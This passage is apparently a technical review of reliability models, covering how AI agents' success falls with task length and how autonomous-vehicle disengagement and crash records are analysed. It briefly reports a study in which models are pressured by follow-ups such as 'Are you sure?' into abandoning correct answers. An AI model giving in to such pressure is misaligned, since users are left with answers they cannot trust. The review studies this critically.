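In the simplest model, an agent has the same probability p of getting each step right, so it completes n steps without an error with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability s:

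n = ln(s)/ln(p).

If steps succeed or fail independently, an agent that is 99% accurate per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, gives it the same chance on a task of 693 steps, about ten times as long.

The formula p^n assumes that all steps are equally hard and that errors are independent. Using it as the chance of completing the whole task also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake.

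### Does success follow p^n?

Mittal (2026) provides the most direct support in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which tested nine language models on four kinds of synthetic task, each 2 to 32 steps long. The tasks were to update several account balances, follow a variable through a series of reassignments, apply edits to a short string, and use a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes. A program checked the answers, and the analysis covers 10,664 runs. Mittal compared three curves on each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve, p^n, did best on 28, and the other eight combinations showed a sudden drop at some length.

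This is weaker support than it sounds, because Mittal tested only a straight line and a sudden drop as alternatives, not a more flexible curve such as the Weibull, whose error rate can rise, fall or stay constant. The samples are also small. In the chain-hopping task, every reported success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per point. Some of those results are far from p^n. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps and 87% of the time at eight. At sixteen steps it succeeded 13% of the time, while a constant error rate matching the eight-step result would give 76%.

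Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises during a run. But agents in the study rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy per step would fall even if the hazard were constant, because more runs would already have gone wrong. Testing for a rising hazard requires measuring the error rate among runs that are still correct.

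Mittal uses the average accuracy per step, 61%, to predict success in production. By the formula, eight steps at 61% give a success rate of 2%, but Mittal projects 42% for eight steps and 24% for 100. These figures would make sense if Mittal raised each combination's accuracy to the power of the number of steps and then averaged the results. The 24% would then be an average of some combinations that almost never fail and others that almost always do, so it would not describe any particular agent.

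The tasks also differ from the work Mittal makes projections about. A company's agent would probably update a ledger with a few lines of code, and a coding agent can run tests that reveal its mistakes. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024. Sinha and colleagues asked newer models to look up the number for each word in a long list and add the numbers together, all in a single reply. GPT-5 handled 2,176 of these steps with at least 80% accuracy, which under p^n means about one error in 10,000 steps.

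### Curves with a plateau

With more data, p^n fits poorly. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-5, to repeat one operation many times, such as shifting each letter in a string to the next letter of the alphabet. They usually tested 100 problems at each length. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than p^n allows, and they rejected the constant error rate on all 19 combinations of model and task. Their replacement is

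exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)),

where N is the number of repetitions, β₀ is the initial error rate and α is how fast the error rate grows with N.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that p^n fits poorly, in tests of three models on eight tasks such as reversing a list. They suppose that small errors add up as a model processes a longer input, and that the answer is wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy uses a noise parameter r and the number q of directions in which the model can err. For q = 2, it simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rN²)). The formula fitted most of the data well but failed completely in one case.

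The table compares the curves after setting each to 50% at 100 steps, with α = 1.03 for Hou and colleagues' curve.

| Curve | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p^n | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Hou and colleagues | 92% | 50% | Practically 0% |
| Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 | 94% | 50% | 16% |

The two newer curves nearly agree up to 100 steps and then diverge, much as the two software growth models did. Hou and colleagues found that three other curves with a plateau fit their data about as well as their own curve did.

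Both studies scored only the final answer, so a steep fall in accuracy could mean that later steps are harder, or that every step is harder when the task is long.

### The same steps in a short task and a long one

Ruiqi Zhao separated these explanations in four preregistered experiments. The model gets a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by a coefficient from one list and adds a coefficient from the other. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, so the first 24 answers should be equally hard to find in both. This design tests the prefix assumption, which the survival reading of time-horizon curves depends on.

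In the pilot, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. Under p^n, the error rate per step would be 0.6% in the short version and 1.4% in the long one. The model did better on the short version for 65 problems and on the long version for 17, and it did equally well on both for 18.

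To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Zhao randomly swapped the "short" and "long" labels within each problem, which should make no difference if length doesn't matter. Fewer than one in 10,000 random relabellings gave a gap as large as the real one. On new problems, the gap was 14.0 points, 12.8 with different sampling settings, and 9.5 in a third experiment. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which Zhao tested at 48 and 96 steps because 48 was too easy, the gap was 31.5 points. Some of that came from runs with no readable answer, but the gap was still at least 22.8 points when Zhao counted them all as correct.

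Most of Qwen3-8B's extra errors came late in the steps that both versions shared. In the second experiment, at the recommended sampling settings, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct after step 18 failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended there, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The first six steps were about equally reliable in both versions.

To find the cause, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the 48-entry lists but asked for only the first 24 answers, which required an extra sentence in the instructions. The longer lists contributed 11.5 points to the 9.5-point gap, the request for more answers contributed 1.3, and the extra sentence contributed −3.3. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, they explained about half of the gap, and asking for more answers also had a clear effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has trouble finding the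 right entry in a longer list or makes more mistakes because it writes a longer chain of reasoning.

Mittal concluded that the number of steps matters and context length does not, because success fell faster when the agent saw a shortened history. But shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier work, so the two results don't directly conflict.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the level of the short task. An operator could split a task this way only if something reliable checked the intermediate answer.

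Accuracy can also fall when a prompt combines unrelated questions. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several into one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points of accuracy. In the open models, the reasoning per question shrank roughly as the number of questions to the power −0.54, which leaves about 29% of the usual reasoning when there are ten. Questions that normally needed long reasoning were affected most. Shorter reasoning doesn't explain Zhao's result, since Qwen3-8B wrote more per step on the longer chains.

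The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but they used only two small models and one kind of arithmetic, without tools or an environment. The error rate also varied between sets of problems. In steps 19 to 24 of the short task, it was 1.8% in one experiment and 5.4% in another under the same conditions. Whether the assumption fails on METR's tasks depends on whether tasks that take people longer also start with longer inputs, which nobody has measured.

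### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested independence by tampering with a model's history. In their task, the model keeps a running total, adding one number per turn. They score each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake does not count against later turns.

Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. The largest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test did best, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Accuracy also declined, though less, when the history was entirely correct, but larger models mostly avoided this decline. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected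 by wrong answers in their history.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that different parts of the same step can have very different hazards. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time, and had to count them, do a small sum and flag any code it had seen before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but its hazard for misjudging duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterward. Most of the rise came from errors on repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can only occur late, and from false alarms on new codes. The model did not get worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier. A hazard can therefore rise because the later steps are different, even if the model gets no worse at any one kind of step.

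The counter was reliable only while nothing disturbed it. Irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs. When Serval secretly added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts, the model carried on from the wrong number every time. A reminder of the correct count before each message corrected the count within two steps.

Agents on realistic tasks also make errors in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on benchmarks of software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. For software engineering and computer use, human-checked labels mark every step as correct or incorrect.

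| Kind of work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

At the software-engineering rates, 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If the errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length) would have none. With these clusters, about 43% would. Assuming independence therefore overstates how many runs contain an error.

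Rahman and colleagues interpret the table as showing that one error causes the next. That is probably part of the explanation, but runs on hard tasks contain more wrong steps throughout, which would produce the same pattern even if no error caused another. The tampering experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence of a causal effect, though only for models that do not reason first. An agent that reasons may ignore a wrong answer in its history, but it still has to work without a file it has deleted.

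Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used the language model Claude to find where errors began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, but its effect usually appeared much later. A constant hazard would also put the median this early if runs averaged nearly four faults each, so the result doesn't show that the hazard falls. Distinguishing a falling hazard from a constant one would require successful runs for comparison. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it.

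### Survival models of dialogue

In a conversation, the natural unit of exposure is the turn. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models on a benchmark of 700 questions in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. After a model answered a question correctly, the tester sent up to eight follow-ups designed to make it change its answer, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who disagrees. The event being timed is the first answer that departs from the correct one. A conversation with no such answer by the eighth follow-up is censored, meaning the analyst knows only that the model stayed correct for at least that long.

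They compared three families of model:

- The Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard, which can have any shape over time, by a factor that depends on the covariates. It assumes that this factor has the same effect at every turn.
- Accelerated failure time models assume that the covariates stretch or shrink the time to failure, which follows a Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic distribution.
- Random survival forests average many decision trees and assume no particular formula.

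The main covariates measure drift, which is how much the prompts change in meaning from turn to turn. Other covariates include the subject, the difficulty and the model.

A sharp change between consecutive prompts was associated with a much higher hazard, but a large total drift over the conversation was associated with a lower one. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that models adapt. Frailty is a simpler explanation, because a model that has already withstood several sharp changes is probably answering a question it handles well. The follow-ups also came from eight fixed templates, so drift largely reflects the order of the templates.

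The Weibull model correctly predicted which of two held-out conversations would fail first 87.4% of the time, against 86.1% for the basic Cox model and 84.5% for the forest. The models differed more in their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. It was about 0.18 for the accelerated models and 0.34 for the Cox models. The paper attributes this gap to the Cox models' proportional-hazards assumption, which the data violated for sharp changes between prompts.

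However, always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the Cox predictions were worse than an uninformed guess. The cause is more likely an error in calculating the probabilities than a mildly wrong assumption. The log-normal model scored 0.000 at the last turn, which is implausible because over a third of the conversations in the monitoring test survived. The accelerated models use summaries of drift over a whole conversation, so their forecasts may have used information from later turns. Alternatively, the scoring may have left out the survivors. The comparison between model families is therefore not reliable.

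Li, Krishnan and Padman also turned the Weibull model into an alarm, which they tested only on recorded conversations. Of the 140 test conversations, 63% failed. The alarm went off before the failure in 76% of these, typically two turns ahead, but it also went off in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. So 87% of the conversations with an alarm failed. If only 5% of conversations failed in actual use and the alarm went off at the same rates, about 17% of the conversations with an alarm would fail.

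### From step records to a failure rate in service

End-of-task results usually cannot show whether longer tasks make their early steps harder. Zhao proves that as long as success falls with length, a single survival curve passes through all the success rates and so fits them as well as the true explanation does. A benchmark could detect the effect by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, provided that its short and long tasks begin the same way.

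Step records also show failures unrelated to the model's skill, which a final score records only as wrong answers. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs by one multi-agent system and found that 26 ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written.

However, the error rates from step records do not carry over to other work. The table shows p^n for rates from several of the experiments.

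| Source | Step | Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps under p^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal | Average over four synthetic tasks | 39% | Practically 0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software-engineering action after a correct one | 3.0% | 5% |
| Zhao, pilot | Multiplication and addition in a 24-step task | 0.57% | 56% |
| Serval | Checking for a duplicate, before step 200 | 0.19% | 83% |
| Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 | Looking up a number and adding it | 0.01% | 99% |

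Much of this range comes from what each experimenter counted as a step, though the models differ too. A deployed agent's steps vary from opening a file to choosing a design, and nobody has published how often each kind occurs or fails.

Only the software-engineering row comes from realistic work, and it shows a further difficulty. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, no single mistake marked where the run went wrong, so those runs lack the event that a time-to-first-error model requires.

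Recovery from mistakes also depends on the setting. Software-engineering agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they had made a mistake, because failing tests exposed the errors, while computer-use agents did so in only 19%. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step tasks. It would complete 82% of all such tasks with a 72% recovery rate and 49% with a 19% rate. Most synthetic tasks don't give the agent feedback like failing tests, so they cannot measure this difference.

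## Road tests with safety drivers: models fitted to disengagement records

Exposure data is usually lacking for learned systems in real use, but tests of self-driving cars in California are an important exception. For over a decade, the state made companies report how far each car drove and when a human took over from the software. Statisticians have fitted several of the models described earlier to these reports.

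### The California reporting scheme

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has run a programme that lets companies with a permit test autonomous cars on public roads with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat and can take control if necessary. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes the reporting rules. A disengagement happens when the technology fails or when the driver needs to take control to keep the car safe, and either the car or the driver can start it. Once a year, each company reported the date, location and cause of every disengagement, the car's identification number, and each car's monthly autonomous mileage. Companies reported collisions separately, within 10 days. Before December 2017, the disengagement reports gave only monthly totals,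 without dates.

The California DMV dropped disengagement reports in new rules that it adopted on 28 April 2026 and announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it explained that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the definition Hong, Min and colleagues give. If companies also interpreted the rule differently from one another, their counts are not comparable.

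The industry had opposed an expansion of disengagement reporting and asked for a narrower measure, which the DMV accepted. Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. They must submit a year of these reports when they apply to change what their driverless cars may do. The new rules also cover hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic. According to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, the Teamsters union's lawsuit over the rules concerns heavy trucks, not reporting.

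### Forecasting the next disengagement

The first models of the California data were simple. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) used linear regression and found that disengagements per mile fell as companies drove more miles, but stayed above the companies' own targets. Merkel (2018) used least squares to fit growth models to total counts from 2015 to 2017. Ordinary least squares treats counts of 2 and 50 as equally precise, although the standard deviation of a Poisson count is about 1.4 when its mean is 2 and 7 when its mean is 50.

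In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues paid more attention to whether the forecasts came true. They fitted eight growth models, including Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and Duane's model (the power law described earlier), to the 528 disengagements Waymo had reported over 51 months. They did not choose a model in advance, because decades of work on conventional software have found no model that is always best, and plausible assumptions have been a poor guide to a model's accuracy. After each disengagement, every model forecast the miles to the next one using only the distances between earlier disengagements, so each forecast was tested on unseen data.

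Goel-Okumoto gave the most optimistic forecasts, and the Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall models were more pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues used a u-plot to find out which forecasts were biased. For each gap, they calculated u, the forecast probability of a gap no longer than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 10% of the values should be below 0.1 and half below 0.5. The u-plot shows the actual share below each value, and unbiased forecasts give a diagonal line. An optimistic model predicts longer gaps than those observed, so the u values are small and the line runs above the diagonal.

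Suppose a model forecasts a mean gap between disengagements of 10,000 miles when the true mean is 5,000, and the gaps follow an exponential distribution. The forecast gives a 50% chance of a disengagement within 6,930 miles, but the true chance is 75%. Three quarters of the u values will then be below 0.5.

Recalibration uses this error to correct the next forecast. If F(t) is the forecast probability of a disengagement within t miles and G is the curve on the u-plot from past forecasts, the corrected probability is

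F*(t) = G(F(t)).

In the example, the corrected forecast gives a probability of 75% whenever the model gives 50%. This lowers the forecast median from 6,930 miles to 3,470, the true value.

Most of the eight models gave forecasts for Waymo that were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, though it made Musa-Okumoto slightly too pessimistic.

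A model can have a good u-plot and still forecast badly. If it is too optimistic for the first 250 gaps and too pessimistic for the next 250, the errors can cancel and keep the u-plot near the diagonal. Recalibration would then correct little, since it assumes that the model keeps erring in the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the models gap by gap. For each gap between disengagements, they divided the probability density that one model had given to that gap by the density that a second model had given to it. They then multiplied these ratios over the whole record. If the product keeps rising, the first model is more accurate. In the example, the first model has the correct mean of 5,000 miles and the second is the optimistic model. A 3,000-mile gap multiplies the product by about 1.5, and a 15,000-mile gap divides it by about 2.2. The product typically grows by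 a factor of 1.2 per gap, so it exceeds 100 million after 100 gaps.

After roughly the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models with roughly similar forecasts all began to outperform recalibrated Goel-Okumoto, and their leads grew at the same rate. Their shared forecast, a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, is the study's best estimate. If the miles between disengagements are exponentially distributed, the mean is 10,100 to 11,500 miles, or about 0.09 to 0.10 disengagements per 1,000 miles.

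### The simulated gaps

Zhao and colleagues mention an important limit of these tests in a footnote. The data gave only monthly totals, but the software they used needed the distances between successive disengagements. They therefore placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's miles, as a Poisson process would.

With about ten disengagements a month, roughly nine in ten of the gaps between them fell within a single month, so the lengths of those gaps came from the simulation. If Waymo's cars had disengaged five times in one afternoon at the same roadworks, the simulation would have scattered the five events over the month. Zhao and colleagues repeated the simulation to check whether the placement of events affected the results, but each repetition also assumed that events were scattered over the month.

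The u-plots can therefore show whether a model followed the trend from month to month, but not whether disengagements were independent within a month, because the simulation made them independent. The simulation may also have favoured models that assume a Poisson process, such as Musa-Okumoto.

### Four companies, car by car

Dated disengagement reports allowed Hong, Min and colleagues to build a more detailed model, using data from December 2017 to November 2019 for the four companies that tested most.

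| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |

In their model, the disengagements of car i follow a non-homogeneous Poisson process with rate

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) xᵢ(t).

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is a baseline rate per 1,000 miles shared by all the company's cars. Companies reported miles by month, so the researchers assumed a car drove equally far on each day of a month. Time is measured in calendar days for the whole fleet and does not restart for each car. A car that joins in month 20 therefore begins at the fleet's current rate, which makes sense if most of the improvement comes from software that all the cars run.

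They tried three formulas for the cumulative baseline, the integral of λ₀(t): the Musa-Okumoto logarithm; the Gompertz curve, a·c^(b^t) − a·c, which can be S-shaped; and a(1 − exp(−bt^c)), the Goel-Okumoto curve with an extra exponent, which reliability engineers call the Weibull model. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus 2 for each fitted parameter. A lower AIC is better, but a difference of one or two points means little.

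| Company | Musa-Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2769.8 | 2769.7 | 2770.6 | 2756.2 |
| Cruise | 2051.3 | 2047.4 | 2048.3 | 2046.1 |
| Pony AI | 499.8 | 504.6 | 498.7 | 479.7 |
| Zoox | 687.7 | 689.6 | 689.4 | 688.8 |

Each of the three formulas fit best for at least one company, and for Waymo they fit almost equally well. The choice between them matters when they are used to predict beyond the data. Two years after the last report, the Gompertz curve for Waymo falls to about 0.011 disengagements per 1,000 miles. A Musa-Okumoto curve that started at 0.1 and fell by 40% during the study would be at about 0.043 at that point, nearly four times as high.

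For Zoox, the fitted Musa-Okumoto curve reduced to a constant rate. A constant rate has one parameter instead of two, so its AIC would be 685.7, the lowest for that company. Hong, Min and colleagues did not list a constant rate as a candidate for any company, so readers can't tell from the table how strong the evidence for a trend is.

### The spline check

The last column of the table is for a flexible curve that assumes no particular formula. Hong, Min and colleagues built it as a weighted sum of splines that each start at zero and only rise. The weights can't be negative, so the curve, like a cumulative count, never goes down. They used AIC to decide how many pieces it should have.

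They then checked the three formulas against a 95% band around the spline curve. They gave every car a random weight, refitted the curve, repeated this many times, and widened the band until 95% of the refitted curves lay entirely inside it. A formula is consistent with the data if its curve stays within the band, as all three did for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. For Pony AI, the band was very wide, and all three formulas tracked the cumulative number of disengagements poorly.

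For Waymo, the two checks seem to conflict. The formulas stayed inside the band, but the spline's AIC is 13.5 points lower than the best formula's, a large difference. This is probably because the band surrounds a cumulative curve. If the rate doubles for a few weeks and then drops back, the cumulative curve barely moves, but the likelihood changes a good deal. Passing the band check therefore shows that a formula gets the overall trend about right, but it is much weaker evidence that the formula describes the rate in any given month.

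In simulations averaging 1.8 disengagements per car, the band reliably rejected a clearly wrong Gompertz curve only when there were many cars. Pony AI had 23 cars and Zoox had 32, both fewer than the smallest simulated fleet of 50, so the check has little power for them.

### Which fleets improved

Hong, Min and colleagues conclude that the cars became more reliable overall during the two years. Cruise's fitted rate fell from about 0.23 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6.

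Pony AI's rate fell about a hundredfold, from 10 to 0.1, but the starting point is shaky, and the size of the drop depends heavily on two cars. They accounted for all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days, when each drove about 10 miles a day. Together they covered at most about 4,000 miles in that period, or 2% of the company's total.

The paper describes Waymo's rate as falling from near 0.1 to about 0.05, but its published Gompertz parameters give a rate that starts at 0.076, peaks at 0.094 after about eight months, and ends at 0.056. Waymo may well have improved, but the fitted rate falls only in the last 16 months.

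### Differences between cars

Some cars might disengage more often than others over the same distance, perhaps because of a badly fitted sensor or a nervous driver. Hong, Min and colleagues tested for this with a frailty model, which multiplies each car's disengagement rate by a random factor drawn from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1.

The estimated variance of this factor was 0.0001 for Waymo, zero to four decimal places for Cruise and Pony AI, and 0.02 for Zoox. The p-values ranged from 0.84 to 0.997, so there was no sign that the cars differed.

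The test could have missed moderate differences between cars because a typical car had few disengagements, about 1.8 at Waymo and 0.5 at Cruise. By a rough calculation that assumes every car drove the same mileage, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a variance of about 0.2 at Waymo and 0.4 at the other three companies. A variance of 0.2 means that cars' rates typically differ from the average by about 45%.

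For Pony AI, if few other cars were driving in the early months, the model can't distinguish a problem with those two cars from a problem with the software at the time. It attributes the high disengagement rate to time, so it estimates little difference between the cars.

### The same records by month

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler method. They totalled each company's disengagements and miles by month and fitted a Poisson model in which the logarithm of the rate changes linearly, with slope β per month. They applied the quasi-Poisson correction, which multiplies the standard errors by the square root of the Pearson ratio φ.

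| Company | Slope β | Change in rate per month | φ | Corrected standard error of β | AIC advantage of the spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | −2.1% | 2.03 | 0.016 | 13.5 |
| Cruise | −0.072 | −7.0% | 1.09 | 0.012 | 1.3 |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | −13.6% | 2.99 | 0.042 | 19.0 |
| Zoox | +0.008 | +0.8% | 1.12 | 0.023 | −1.1 |

The last column compares the spline with the best of the three formulas in the analysis by Hong, Min and colleagues. The spline's advantage is large for Waymo and Pony AI, the two companies whose monthly counts varied too much for a Poisson model. Both results probably come from rises and falls in the disengagement rate that a smooth trend doesn't follow. The spline fits them as part of the trend, while Pan and colleagues treat them as noise.

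For Waymo, the standard error before correction was 0.011, which put the slope 1.9 standard errors below zero, slightly short of the usual 5% significance threshold. After the correction, the slope was only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The estimated slope implies a 38% fall in the rate between the first month and the last, but the 95% interval runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that one should keep monitoring Waymo and not report progress.

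Waymo may still have improved. If the same slope and scatter had continued, seven or eight more months of data would have brought the slope to the edge of significance. Cruise's improvement is clear in both analyses. So is Pony AI's, though that result still depends on the early months, when the company drove very little. Zoox's slope is close to zero, but its interval is so wide that the rate could have halved or tripled.

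Pony AI's φ of 2.99 also needs careful interpretation, because a few months with a disengagement but a very low expected count could account for much of it. In a month with an expected count of 0.1, a single disengagement adds 8.1 to the sum from which φ is calculated.

### Why the cars look alike and the months do not

The frailty test found that cars hardly differ, while Waymo's monthly counts vary about twice as much as a Poisson model predicts. These results are compatible because the frailty test compares cars over the whole period, and φ measures variation between months for the whole fleet.

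Suppose that 100 cars drive the same distance every month for two years. In odd months, the fleet runs on easy roads and each car averages 0.05 disengagements. In even months, it runs on hard roads and each car averages 0.15. Every car then has the same expected total of 2.4 disengagements, so a frailty test would correctly show no difference between them. But the fleet's expected count is 5 in odd months and 15 in even ones, so the monthly counts would have a variance of 35 and a mean of 10, a ratio of 3.5.

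Anything that affects the whole fleet at once, such as a software release, a move to a new district or a new instruction to drivers, would have this effect. Pan and colleagues suggest changes in routes and fleet composition as possible causes. An analyst could investigate by adding a random effect for each month to the car-by-car model, along with the software version if the company disclosed it, but neither study did this.

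The bootstrap band that Hong, Min and colleagues used reweights cars, not months, so a bad month for the whole fleet appears in every refitted curve as if it were a real feature of the trend.

### What a disengagement measures

All of these models treat a disengagement as a failure of the car. Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue that disengagements are not an indicator of safety, because they also depend on the driver. A driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable, or out of nervousness when the car was about to do the right thing. A dangerous moment may also pass without a disengagement if neither the car nor the driver notices it and no accident follows.

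The most serious criticism of these models is that drivers' behavior changes as the car improves. People who rarely need to intervene tend to pay less attention and trust the car more. Suppose a fleet meets 20 dangerous situations per 100,000 miles, and drivers take over in 90% of them. They also take over 12 times unnecessarily, which makes 30 disengagements. A year later, better software has reduced the dangerous situations to 15 over the same distance, but drivers take over in only 60% of them, plus 3 times unnecessarily. Disengagements have fallen by 60%, from 30 to 12, but dangerous situations have fallen by only 25%, and the number that drivers missed has risen from 2 to 6.

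Disengagement counts also depend on company policy. A company that tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait. Because the counts are published, companies have a reason to lower them, even in ways that don't make the cars safer.

Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable. Zoox's disengagement rate was seven times Waymo's, but Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, and the data set that Hong, Min and colleagues analysed has no covariates for speed or type of road. Even a perfect model of these counts could not separate the effect of the software from the effects of the streets and the safety drivers. Trends within one company are somewhat safer to interpret, but only if its routes and its instructions to safety drivers stay the same.

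Zhao and colleagues make a second objection, which would apply even if every disengagement were a genuine failure. As with any growth curve, a downward trend can't rule out that the latest software update made the system less reliable. If the forecast median distance to the next disengagement is 7,500 miles, an update that doubled the disengagement rate would cut the median to 3,750 miles. A gap that short or shorter wouldn't be surprising, because it has a 29% chance even if nothing has changed. An analyst would typically need about 15 disengagements, or 80,000 miles, for 20-to-1 evidence that the rate had doubled.

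### Forecasts for planning tests

Zhao and colleagues recommend the growth models for planning road tests and do not propose using them to decide whether a car is safe. Planning depends on how often drivers will take over for any reason, because a manager has to schedule engineers to review the unnecessary takeovers too.

The forecast for Waymo implies about nine disengagements in the next 100,000 miles, which is slightly less than the fleet's average monthly mileage in the later data. The manager should expect between 3 and 15 disengagements if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, but roughly 1 to 18 with the overdispersion that Pan and colleagues found. A manager using the Poisson range might be alarmed by a month with 17 disengagements and wrongly blame the latest release.

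This defence seems right, but it covers much less than the growth models might appear to offer. It also assumes that the drivers' habits stay the same, though a planner would notice a change because the forecasts would become less accurate.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could support a safety claim by serving as evidence for the prior in conservative Bayesian inference. The company would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from its log and add the dangers that drivers missed. The forecasts would also have to be well calibrated at high confidence, so that events given a 99% chance happen 99% of the time. The Waymo record is too short to check this well. Among 528 forecasts, about 5 such events should fail to happen if the true figure is 99% and about 11 if it is 98%, and these counts are hard to tell apart. Most of the gaps in that record were also simulated.

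### The measures that replace disengagements

The new California reports remove some of the driver's influence, because the rules the state's DMV adopted define a hard-braking event by physical limits. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. For each event, the company must state what the car was braking for, how far away that object was and how fast the gap was closing. Companies must file monthly reports of these events and of the miles each car drove, starting 120 days after the rules take effect.

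These records could support the extrapolation from near misses described earlier, because dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. The method's main weakness would remain, since a car doesn't brake for an obstacle it has failed to detect.

The mileage doesn't quite match the events either. Companies must report hard braking only on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more, but the mileage report gives each car's total on all public roads. A company that moved its tests from city streets to faster roads could appear to brake hard more often per mile even if its software had not changed. An analyst would need the miles split by speed limit to correct for this.

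The new system-failure reports leave out routine takeovers, which answers one objection to disengagement counts. They still depend on the driver noticing the problem and the company classifying it as a malfunction. It is less clear how a company should classify a takeover when the software worked as designed but made a bad decision. If companies classify these takeovers differently, the new counts will be as hard to compare as the old ones.

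## Driverless operation: crash and insurance records

When a company takes the safety driver out of the car, there are no disengagements to count, and crashes become the main evidence of reliability. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, but not their mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough driverless mileage for researchers to calculate crash rates, so nearly all the evidence concerns one fleet.

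### From crash reports to a ratio

The usual comparison treats crashes as a Poisson process with a constant rate. The analyst divides the driverless cars' crashes by their miles, does the same for human drivers in the same areas, and takes the ratio of the two rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the counts for a worked example. All three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers.

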